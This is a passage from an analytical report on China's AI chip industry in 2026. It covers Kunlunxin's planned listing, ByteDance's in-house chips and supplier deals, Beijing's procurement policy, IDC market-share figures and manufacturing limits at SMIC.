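Nearly half of those outside sales would then come from ByteDance, so Kunlunxin would depend less on Baidu and more on Baidu's competitor. But at a valuation of 97 times sales, an extra 1.5 billion yuan of revenue would in theory support another 145 billion yuan of market value. Investors would be unwise to apply that multiple to a single order that ByteDance might not repeat. Still, the calculation shows why having ByteDance as a customer could be worth far more to the people selling Kunlunxin's shares than the profit on the chips.

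People connected with the listing therefore had a motive to publicise ByteDance's interest, and Reuters published its report less than two weeks before the valuation became public. Nothing in the report shows that its sources were connected with the listing. ByteDance had a motive to play down its interest, since it gained nothing from helping a competitor sell shares, and this may be one reason a person close to the company denied the interest so quickly.

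### The position in December 2026

The Baidu executive quoted in August said the listing was making steady progress. No later report appears to show that Kunlunxin has received approval, published a prospectus or set a price in either Hong Kong or Shanghai. KrASIA reported in December 2025 that the company expected to complete the listing by 2027, so the listing isn't necessarily delayed.

Baidu's market value gives some reason to doubt the $50 billion target. Baidu was worth about $36 billion in June and HK$190 billion, or roughly $24 billion, on 17 November. Kunlunxin will remain its subsidiary, which normally means Baidu keeps more than half of the votes. If Baidu also kept half of the shares, they would be worth $25 billion at the target price, slightly more than all of Baidu was worth on 17 November.

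That comparison is weaker because investors seem to discount Baidu's other assets. Its cash and investments, before debts, total 276.6 billion yuan (about $41 billion), which also exceeds its market value. Investors may doubt that Baidu will ever pass this wealth on to them, whatever price Kunlunxin obtains.

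## The chips ByteDance designs itself

ByteDance has been trying to design its own AI chips since 2019, and if it succeeded, it wouldn't need to buy them from Baidu or any other chipmaker. In 2026 it finished designing an inference chip, known in some accounts as SeedChip, but its performance was disappointing. ByteDance also has a separate project to develop a CPU, the general-purpose processor in every server, which involves the American chipmaker Qualcomm.

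### SeedChip

ByteDance began building its AI chip team in 2019, according to a LatePost report summarised in TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). The team modelled its chip on Google's TPU, which does most of its arithmetic in a large grid of multipliers. Each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip accesses memory less often.

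The fullest account of the plan is a Reuters report from 11 February 2026, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). According to the report, ByteDance wanted sample chips by the end of March and at least 100,000 finished inference chips during the year. One source said production could gradually rise to 350,000. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information about the project "inaccurate" but didn't say which part was wrong.

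In July 钛媒体, citing only "reports", added that the team had more than 1,000 people and that all 100,000 chips were for ByteDance's own services, such as Douyin and Doubao. All About Industries' *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung* also puts the team at 1,000, but it draws on Reuters and Chinese trade media, so both figures may come from the same source.

钛媒体 also says the chip reached tape-out in March 2026. Tape-out is when designers send the finished design to the factory, which then usually needs months to make the first chips, so a March tape-out doesn't fit with samples by the end of March. The Chinese word, 流片, can also mean the trial production run, so 钛媒体 may be describing the arrival of the samples. Otherwise the project was already a few months late.

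LatePost reported in November that the chip had taped out that year but had performed below expectations, and that the team was working on a successor. The team's head, Shi Yunfeng, had submitted a resignation. TechNode's summary doesn't give the size of the shortfall. It also doesn't use the name SeedChip, but the dates match closely enough that this is very probably the same chip.

No report up to early December 2026 appears to show ByteDance mass-producing the chip or running its services on it. It may have made a small batch, but with a successor on the way it had less reason to fill its data centres with the first version. In early December ByteDance disclosed that it had completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai's Chinese service. The article doesn't name the chips, but they probably weren't SeedChips, which ByteDance designed for inference.

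The Information describes another ByteDance inference chip, similar in structure to those of the American designer Groq. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is extremely fast but very small. Groq's first chip holds about 230 MB, so the model in the earlier example, with 20 GB of parameters, would need about 87 chips. ByteDance is working with the Chinese startup InnoStar Semiconductor to build the startup's memory technology into the new chip. If that memory is denser than Groq's, ByteDance would need fewer chips per model and might also not need scarce HBM. The chip could be the successor that LatePost mentions or a parallel project.

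### From TSMC to Samsung

The earlier reports name TSMC as the manufacturer. In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing an AI chip with the American designer Broadcom. TMTPost's *ByteDance Partners With Broadcom to Develop Advanced AI Chips* describes it as a 5-nanometre chip that would comply with US export rules. The Information later reported that ByteDance had designed two chips and wanted TSMC to mass-produce them by 2026.

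| Date of report | Manufacturer | What the report describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | TSMC | One 5-nanometre chip, designed with Broadcom | TMTPost, from Reuters |
| Before 2026 | TSMC | Two chips, in mass production by 2026 | The Information |
| February 2026 | Samsung, still in talks | At least 100,000 inference chips in 2026 | Mo and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Samsung | A 6-nanometre chip, tape-out in March 2026 | 钛媒体 |

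The simplest explanation is that ByteDance changed its plans before February 2026. US limits on foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers may have disrupted the TSMC plan, but they also apply to Samsung, so they don't explain why ByteDance chose it. Memory is a better explanation, because Samsung makes memory chips as well as processors, and TSMC doesn't sell memory. One of the sources told Mo and colleagues that the talks included access to memory, which was in exceptionally short supply, and that this made the deal particularly attractive.

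The change would have been expensive. Each manufacturer has its own design rules, so engineers can't use one company's layout at another without changing it, and 6-nanometre technology is older than 5-nanometre. Redoing the layout may have caused some of the delay between the 2024 plan and the 2026 tape-out.

If samples were due by the end of March, a factory must already have been making them while ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung in February, so the talks were probably about mass production. No later report appears to confirm that the companies signed a contract for it.

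### The CPU and Qualcomm

A CPU runs a server's operating system and sends work to its AI chips. It also runs much of the software AI agents use, so a company launching agents needs more CPUs as well as more AI chips. But a CPU is far too slow at AI arithmetic to replace a Zhikai or Kunlunxin chip.

ByteDance has a separate reason to want its own CPU. The Chinese-language newsletter techsoda1, in *ByteDance傳推進自研CPU與高通AI晶片合作,擴大AI基礎設施布局*, reports that Intel and AMD, the main suppliers, had raised their prices by 10–35% in recent months. Intel had also warned Chinese customers that they might wait up to six months for server CPUs.

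According to *ByteDance Developing Custom CPU Chips to Support Agentic AI Rollout*, the project was at an early stage in spring 2026 and the company had approached several outside partners for help. The Next Web's *ByteDance is building its own CPUs on Arm and RISC-V* (2026) describes work on two instruction sets, the basic commands a processor can carry out. Arm, a British company, charges for the use of its instruction set, while RISC-V is free. Chinese policymakers have endorsed RISC-V as a way to depend less on foreign technology.

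Chen and Cao (2026) report in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (*South China Morning Post*, 29 June) that ByteDance aimed to finish the design by early 2027 at the latest and start mass production in the second half of that year. One of their sources said ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025. That seems to conflict with the "early stage" in the other report, unless that description applied only to the new generation. If the source is right, the CPU is further along than SeedChip.

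Qualcomm was helping to speed up development of the CPU and find factory capacity for it. Other reports describe up to three more roles for Qualcomm, none clearly involving the CPU. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that ByteDance would buy millions of Qualcomm's ASICs, chips built for one narrow kind of work. A separate Bloomberg source said Qualcomm would also handle production of a chip ByteDance had already designed. In June, InfoQuest's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), a Thai summary of a Reuters report, described talks about Qualcomm designing custom chips for ByteDance, possibly including video processors.

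| Qualcomm's reported role | Whose chip | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Supply millions of AI chips | Qualcomm's | Agreement reached, May 2026 |
| Take a finished design through production | ByteDance's, not named | Part of the same partnership |
| Design custom chips, perhaps for video | ByteDance's | In talks, June 2026, with production targeted by the end of the year |
| Speed up the next CPU and secure factory capacity | ByteDance's | Under way, June 2026 |

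The design that ByteDance had finished by May could be SeedChip, but none of these reports connects the two. It can't be the new CPU, which ByteDance didn't expect to finish until early 2027.

The confusion between the projects is understandable. The TechRadar story *Chinese firm that created TikTok now wants to build an AI accelerator* (Udinmwen, 2026) is about the CPU, but its headline refers to a rival to Nvidia "within months". A reader could reasonably conclude that ByteDance was about to have its own replacement for Nvidia's GPUs, but the CPU does not replace them.

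### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

ByteDance knows which models it runs, how long the prompts are and how quickly users need an answer. It can choose the balance of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to match and leave out functions it doesn't need, whereas a chipmaker with hundreds of customers has to design for all of them. LatePost's sources said the aim was better performance and power efficiency on ByteDance's own AI work.

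This advantage can disappear during development, because a chip takes years to design and models change every few months. A chip designed around ByteDance's short requests of early 2025 would have been poorly suited to the long agent tasks that had become common by the time it was ready.

Designing its own chips also lets ByteDance avoid part of a supplier's profit margin, but it still has to pay a profit to the factory, the memory maker and any design partner, such as Qualcomm. It also gains limited control over supply. Chips made by Samsung would not compete with Huawei's and Cambricon's for production at SMIC, but ByteDance would still have to wait for capacity at a factory it does not own.

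### How many chips would pay for the design

The saving on each chip has to cover the cost of designing it, so the break-even number is:

chips needed = design cost ÷ saving per chip

ByteDance's design cost is not public, so the 2.5 billion yuan used here is an assumption. About 2.1 billion yuan of it is for 1,000 people working for three years at 705,500 yuan a year each, the average for Cambricon's research staff. The other 400 million yuan is for trial production, design software and licensed components.

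Suppose each chip costs ByteDance 25,000 yuan to make and does the same work as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which costs about 50,000 yuan:

2.5 billion ÷ 25,000 = 100,000 chips

That equals the minimum ByteDance reportedly planned for 2026, so a project of this size could plausibly pay for itself. The exact match is a coincidence of round numbers.

The result depends heavily on which chip ByteDance would otherwise buy. The assumed saving for the Zhikai is Iluvatar CoreX's whole gross margin of 35.6%. For the next two rows, it is half the price. For the last, it is about 70%, a figure from Robin Li's account of Baidu's own chips that probably leaves out the design cost.

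| Chip that ByteDance would otherwise buy | Price | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhikai | 12,000 yuan | 4,270 yuan | 585,000 |
| Kunlunxin's P800 | 30,000 yuan | 15,000 yuan | 167,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 50,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan | 100,000 |
| Ascend 950PR, with Baidu's saving | 50,000 yuan | 35,000 yuan | 71,000 |

These figures assume that the in-house chip performs as well as the one it replaces. If it does only 70% of the work of a 950PR, each one replaces 35,000 yuan of purchases and saves 10,000 yuan, so ByteDance needs 250,000 of them to break even. At 50%, it saves nothing, however many ByteDance makes. A performance shortfall like the one LatePost reported can therefore make a working chip uneconomic.

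If ByteDance doesn't mass-produce the first chip, savings from the successor would have to cover the cost of both designs. Two more years of the same team and another 400 million yuan would add about 1.8 billion yuan to that cost. At a saving of 25,000 yuan per chip, ByteDance would then need 172,000 chips to break even, about half of the 350,000 it reportedly hoped to reach.

### Replacing purchases or adding to them

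ByteDance's own chip probably replaced few purchases in 2026, if any. In February ByteDance was planning for 100,000 inference chips of its own, and in June it was negotiating to buy 50,000 from Iluvatar CoreX. Either it needed both, or it already suspected that its own chip would be late or slow.

Even if the plan had succeeded, ByteDance would have needed far more chips. If each chip processed 1,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could handle 4.8% of Doubao's June 2026 load, and 350,000 could handle 17%. One of Mo and colleagues' sources said that more than half of the 160 billion yuan planned in the February budget would go towards both Nvidia chips and the in-house project.

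Alibaba has gone much further with its own chips but still buys from others. Its subsidiary T-Head had shipped more than 600,000 Zhenwu AI chips by the end of March 2026, according to IDC figures in 钛媒体, yet Alibaba remained a large customer for Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba now expects T-Head to supply most of its new chips from 2027, which leaves outside suppliers to compete for the rest. ByteDance's suppliers could be in the same position if the successor to SeedChip works.

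For now, custom chips from foreign designers may be a greater threat to Iluvatar CoreX and Kunlunxin. The May report mentioned "millions" of Qualcomm chips, and even one million would be twenty times the reported Iluvatar CoreX order. In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was in advanced talks with MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer best known for phone chips. The deal could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom chip business, after Google. The companies had not finalised it, and no later report appears to confirm it.

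These chips would not satisfy Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese ones. Qualcomm would also need US export licences unless its chips were slow enough to fall below the limits. ByteDance therefore has reason to keep some Chinese suppliers even if the foreign deals go ahead.

A successful in-house chip would threaten Kunlunxin's sales to ByteDance more than Iluvatar CoreX's. ByteDance would save little by replacing a 12,000-yuan Zhikai with its own chip, while a Kunlunxin chip costs much more and comes from a competitor.

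## China's policy on domestic AI chips and their share of the market

The Chinese government can tell public bodies which AI chips to buy, but it influences private companies such as ByteDance less directly, through import approvals, cheap electricity and official guidance. According to IDC, Chinese chipmakers supplied about 41% of the AI chips delivered in China in 2025. Their share was probably more than half in the first half of 2026. Private companies use these chips widely for inference but much less for training.

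### Data centres, electricity and guidance

The strictest reported rule covers data centres with any state funding. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told these data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

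Local governments apply softer pressure. Many of the AI computing centres they were building across the provinces in 2025 carried "implicit directives" to buy Chinese chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters report. Because these directives are unwritten, it is hard to know how consistently officials enforce them.

The best-known subsidy is for electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Those chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. With 40% more electricity at half the price, the power bill per token would be:

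1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the H20's

The full discount therefore more than makes up for the extra consumption, but electricity is only one part of what a token costs.

On 22 May 2026, Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the agency was guiding developers of Chinese models to do more to adapt them to domestic chips, according to a weekly bulletin from a national research centre for industrial control security. Once a company has adapted a model, its next order of the same chips requires less engineering work. The government still influences private buyers mainly by requiring them to get approval to import Nvidia chips.

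### The May 2026 certification

Four days after Li Chao's remarks, two state evaluation centres published the first "secure and reliable" certifications for AI chips. The scheme previously covered products such as computers, servers, operating systems and databases. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li Na, 2026) lists nine chips from seven makers, all certified for three years.

| Maker | Certified chips |
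|---|---|
| Huawei (through its chip unit HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba (through T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame are not on the "secure and reliable" list. An anonymous source told the *South China Morning Post* that companies choose whether to submit products for testing, so a chip's absence doesn't mean it failed. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* relays this and notes that Beijing had already added AI processors from only Cambricon and Huawei to a separate state procurement list in December 2025.

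In practice, the certification serves as a catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned companies and other bodies in Xinchuang, Beijing's long-running campaign to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive systems. The formal obligation is narrower. Under 财政部、工业和信息化部's *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2024), a notice on desktop computers from the finance and industry ministries, Party and government bodies from township level upwards, and the public institutions that support them, must ask for a CPU and an operating system that meet the evaluation's requirements. Other public buyers may leave this out. The ministries use the same wording for servers.

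Neither passage mentions AI chips, and no later notice appears to extend the obligation to them. Now that a list exists, a ministry could extend the obligation with a short amendment. That would be a problem for Kunlunxin, because one of its largest known orders came from China Mobile, a central state-owned company.

ByteDance is a private company, so the list doesn't bind it. The certification, which came three weeks before Reuters reported the talks, could still have made Iluvatar CoreX more attractive, because a cloud business that wants public-sector customers may need certified hardware. But the certified chip's name, KCC-V100X, matches neither the Zhikai nor the Tiangai series. The chip could be an existing product under another name, or one that ByteDance was not discussing.

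### IDC's shipment figures

Nvidia had over 80% of the Chinese market for AI accelerator cards in 2021 and 85% in 2022, according to 钛媒体. Huawei had 10% at that time, Kunlunxin 2% and Cambricon 1%.

Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% by 2025. Suppliers delivered about 4 million AI chips in China that year, 1.65 million of them Chinese. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on IDC's data. Numbers marked "about" in the table are calculated from percentages.

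| Supplier | Chips in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Chips in the first half of 2026 | Share in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | not reported | not reported |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
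| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 45,000 | 1% | not reported | not reported |

The 2025 sales reported in Cambricon's accounts almost exactly match IDC's count. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 implies roughly 109,000 chips, which is close to the estimate in the table.

The five Chinese suppliers with reported shares for early 2026 held a combined 47% of the market. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and AMD held another 19%. If AMD kept its 4% share, the Chinese total was about 62%. Levi Li (2026) had already put the Chinese share above half in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

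Nvidia's figures also give the size of the whole market:

678,000 ÷ 0.34 = about 2 million chips in six months

That is the same rate as in 2025. The market had stopped growing in number of chips, even though demand for AI services was rising quickly, and Chinese suppliers gained by replacing Nvidia. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows still shipped more chips than they had a year earlier.

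IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim of a "zero" share. IDC doesn't say which products it counted. Some may have been older stock that server makers delivered in 2026, less powerful cards that need no US licence, or smuggled chips.

Analysts expect Chinese suppliers' share of the market to keep rising. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported a forecast that both companies would gain substantially, and IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 show that they did. Morgan Stanley expects domestic suppliers to meet 76% of Chinese demand by 2030.

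### Why chips are a poor measure of computing power

IDC counts a slow chip and a fast one equally. Suppose a country receives 100 chips, 41 of them Kunlunxin P800s and 59 Nvidia H200s. A P800 performs 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H200 performs 988 trillion:

domestic computing power = 41 × 345 = 14,145 trillion operations a second

foreign computing power = 59 × 988 = 58,292 trillion operations a second

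domestic share = 14,145 ÷ (14,145 + 58,292) = 20%

A 41% share of the chips is only a 20% share of the arithmetic. Nvidia's better software would probably lower it further.

The answer depends heavily on which Nvidia chip is assumed. Many of the 2.2 million chips that Nvidia delivered in 2025 were probably H20s, which are much slower. The next table uses the same 41 domestic and 59 foreign chips but varies the chip models and the measure.

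| Domestic chip | Foreign chip | Measure | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P800 | H200 | Arithmetic | 20% |
| P800 | H20 | Arithmetic | 62% |
| Ascend 910C | H20 | Memory bandwidth | 36% |
| Zhikai Gen 1 | H20 | Memory bandwidth | 12% |

When the comparison is with Nvidia's H20, counting chips can understate Chinese chips' share of computing power, but it still overstates their share of memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast models generate answers. The domestic share of inference capacity in 2025 was therefore probably below 41%, but nobody can say how far below without knowing the mix of domestic and foreign chip models.

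The uncertainty is larger for 2026. Nvidia supplied about a third as much computing power as Huawei if all Nvidia's chips were H20s, and five times as much if they were all B200s. These estimates generously assume that each of Huawei's 572,000 chips was as fast as its new Ascend 950PR, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. IDC also counts only deliveries in China, so its figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

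### How Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu get their chips

China's other large internet companies have closer ties to particular chipmakers than ByteDance does.

| Company | Main domestic source | Relationship | Other reported Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame | Owns 20.26% | 40,000–50,000 Ascend chips a year, some Kunlunxin chips |
| Alibaba | T-Head | Owns it | About 150,000 Ascend chips a year |
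| Baidu | Kunlunxin | Controls it | None reported |

Alibaba set up T-Head in 2018 by combining a chip designer it had bought with its own research team. In 2019 it put T-Head's first inference chip into the search engine of its shopping site, Taobao. T-Head shipped 265,000 chips in 2025, compared with the 150,000 Ascend chips that Alibaba reportedly buys in a year, although some of T-Head's chips may have gone to other customers. T-Head also has two chips on the May certification list, which should help Alibaba's cloud business compete for government work, while Baidu has no certified chip of its own.

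Tencent designs its own chips only for narrow tasks, such as video processing and network cards. DIGITIMES's *Tencent takes dual-track AI chip route with Canghai V2 and domestic partnerships* (2026) describes the company's strategy as a combination of these chips and chips from outside suppliers. Tencent uses chips from one such supplier, Enflame, for more than a hundred kinds of work, including turning WeChat voice messages into text and recommending advertisements. Enflame used to sell the chips to server makers that Tencent chose, but Tencent began buying them directly in 2025.

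*The Third Supplier*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, puts Tencent's share of Enflame's revenue at 71.84%. That is lower than 钛媒体's figure of 84% for 2025 and may cover an earlier period. Tencent provides most of Enflame's revenue on either figure, but Enflame is a small supplier to Tencent. Its sales to Tencent were 830 million yuan in 2025, about 1% of Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tencent must therefore get most of its computing power elsewhere.

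### Tencent's forecast for the second half of 2026

In May 2026 Tencent's managers said that supplies of Chinese chips would grow in the second half of the year, and that Tencent would then bring them in on a large scale. Tencent's capital expenditure rose from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter to 52.8 billion in the second, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent records negative free cash in Q2 after surge in AI capex*. In the third quarter it reached 81.4 billion, almost as much as in the first half and far above the forecast of 55.4 billion given in 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

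These sums include buildings, land and foreign equipment. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices were high. In August he said Tencent could resell computing capacity it had ordered a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%, according to Yicai's Chinese service. Part of the increase in spending therefore bought no extra computing power.

Later remarks by Tencent's managers are better evidence. In November James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Tencent was still adding capacity through Chinese suppliers. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that he also said domestic chips were producing far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier. According to its results announcement, Tencent also rented out more GPUs in the third quarter and gave more capacity to selling access to its models. This suggests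 it was not short of inference chips.

The forecast seems to have been right for inference. Tencent has not published how many domestic chips it received, so "large scale" could have meant tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands.

### Policy, scarcity or cost

China AI Dispatch argues that ByteDance entered the Iluvatar CoreX talks to protect itself against further US controls, not out of nationalism, and that it would have kept buying Nvidia's inference chips if it had free access to them. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s by January, which supports the second claim, because companies that preferred domestic chips would not have placed those orders.

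Beijing's policy and the scarcity of Nvidia chips are hard to separate as reasons for buying Chinese chips. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to use Chinese designs when Washington agreed to H200 sales. A company that bought Ascend chips in mid-2026 because it couldn't get H200s was therefore responding to a shortage that Beijing was helping to maintain.

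Cost is a separate reason, at least for the cheapest chips. For inference, the most useful comparison is price per unit of memory bandwidth. The table includes the H200 at the price a Chinese university paid in October 2026 and at a third of that, roughly what it would have cost before server prices tripled.

| Chip | Price | Memory bandwidth | Price per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhikai Gen 1 | 12,000 yuan | 0.8 TB/s | 15,000 yuan |
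| Ascend 950PR | 50,000 yuan | 1.6 TB/s | 31,000 yuan |
| H200, a third of the October price | 146,000 yuan | 4.8 TB/s | 30,000 yuan |
| H200, October price | 437,350 yuan | 4.8 TB/s | 91,000 yuan |

At October prices, both Chinese chips are much cheaper than the H200. At the lower H200 price, the Ascend 950PR loses its price advantage, and most buyers would probably choose Nvidia for its better software. The Zhikai would still cost half as much, but the real saving would be smaller because a buyer needs six Zhikai chips to match one H200 and has to pay for the extra servers, power and engineering. Even if both governments lifted their restrictions, ByteDance could reasonably want some Zhikai chips for simple, high-volume work.

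Companies run inference on domestic chips, which are good enough for it, but rent Nvidia chips abroad for training. This also suggests that official pressure has limits, because companies that bought Chinese chips mainly to please Beijing would have reason to train their best models on them too. Pressure probably explains Nvidia's falling share better than it explains which Chinese supplier a company chooses.

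Lau told investors in November that all Chinese companies would probably end up relying on domestic chips, and Tencent's managers expected the latest US restrictions to speed up the shift. A Chinese executive has political reasons to say this in public, but Tencent's spending is consistent with his prediction.

### Training on Chinese chips

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pre-training, in which it learns general patterns from a huge collection of data, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. Pre-training takes the most computing. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found in June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, although developers used those chips widely for inference.

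Some developers were experimenting with Chinese hardware. Shen's article covers five models whose developers used it at some stage, including Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image and LongCat-2.0-Preview, from the food-delivery company Meituan. The five also include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips.

ByteDance disclosed in early December that it had completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. Seed-OSS is a family of openly released models, separate from the flagship Doubao models that ByteDance sells. The result shows that ByteDance can pre-train a useful model on domestic hardware, but not that it would choose to train its best model that way.

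Tencent offers the clearest comparison between inference and training, because its managers discussed both on the same call in November. Lau said Chinese suppliers could fully support inference. But new US limits had reduced the advanced computing power that Chinese companies could rent or build abroad, which might delay Tencent's next model, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). If domestic chips were already good enough for training, Tencent could have moved the work to China without risking a delay.

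## Limits the Chinese suppliers share: manufacturing, memory and software

By September 2026 Chinese AI chips were so scarce that suppliers had to choose which customers to serve first. Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 GPUs, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX and Kunlunxin all have access to few factories that can make advanced chips, face a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and have less mature software than Nvidia.

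The September report is the best evidence that the June talks led to an order, though neither company appears to have announced one. It ranks Iluvatar CoreX third among ByteDance's domestic suppliers, behind Huawei and Cambricon. The figure of 100,000 chips is probably a total for the whole year, since at an assumed price of 12,000 yuan each, Iluvatar CoreX sold only about 54,500 Zhikai chips to all its customers in the first half. At that price, 100,000 chips would be worth 1.2 billion yuan, more than the company's 2025 revenue.

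### Who makes each supplier's chips

All four companies design chips and rely mainly on contract chipmakers, called foundries, to make them. A foundry prints many copies of a design, called dies, on a silicon wafer. A packaging company then joins one or more working dies to the memory.

Chen writes in *Iluvvatar makes GPU microchops* that US sanctions in late 2024 effectively cut Chinese AI chip designers off from TSMC, the leading foundry. A January 2025 US rule also requires other foreign foundries, including Samsung, to presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre or finer technology is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. One way to do so is to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a powerful AI chip.

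That leaves SMIC, China's largest foundry, as the main option. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade.

Huawei has already had to change foundries. A teardown of its Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company. SMIC makes the processor dies for the newer Ascend 950.

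Cambricon made a similar move. TSMC manufactured its older Siyuan 290, while TrendForce estimates that the Siyuan 590 comes from SMIC.

Kunlunxin has used several manufacturers. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis* found Samsung packaging in the first generation and a TSMC die in the second. In 2024 Samsung sold Kunlunxin more than three years' supply of processor dies, according to the Financial Times (2025). The dies were probably for the P800, which entered mass production that year. Kunlunxin's sales have grown since, so the stock may not last until 2027.

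TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) describes two interchangeable versions of the P800's package. One is from Samsung, and the other uses a Chinese interposer, the slice of silicon that connects a processor to its memory. Kunlunxin can therefore do some of the packaging in China, but it will still need a new source of dies.

Baidu has not said who the manufacturer will be. Chen and Wang note in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions* that Baidu's five-year plan doesn't name one. An AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2025) mentions "flexible overseas production". Unless that phrase refers to the P800, it is hard to reconcile with the description of the M100 as a product of an entirely Chinese supply chain.

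Trade press reports in 2021 named TSMC as the maker of Iluvatar CoreX's first GPU, the Tiangai 100, but no public source appears to identify the company's current foundry. Another AI-generated digest, beside Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025), lists a disruption to the company's chip packaging from November 2024 to February 2025, after which the company switched suppliers. The disruption coincided with new US restrictions, so the old supplier probably had to comply with them. Between May and July 2025, the company was also unsure whether it could keep using American chip design software and decided to favour other vendors.

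Chen writes that SMIC's production slots typically go to larger customers such as Huawei, which often forces smaller designers to look elsewhere, but they have few alternatives. China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

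### SMIC's capacity and yield

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by a factor of two or more. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the forecast conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and hoped to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

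Part of the gap may be the difference between factories' capacity and their actual output. The sources may also count different technologies. Huawei's suppliers add to the uncertainty. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported plans for three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, with a combined capacity that could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines as of August 2025.

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 with N+3, its best process in mass production. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, which found transistors packed about as densely as in TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to build up each fine pattern through repeated exposures and etching steps, which adds cost and creates more chances for defects.

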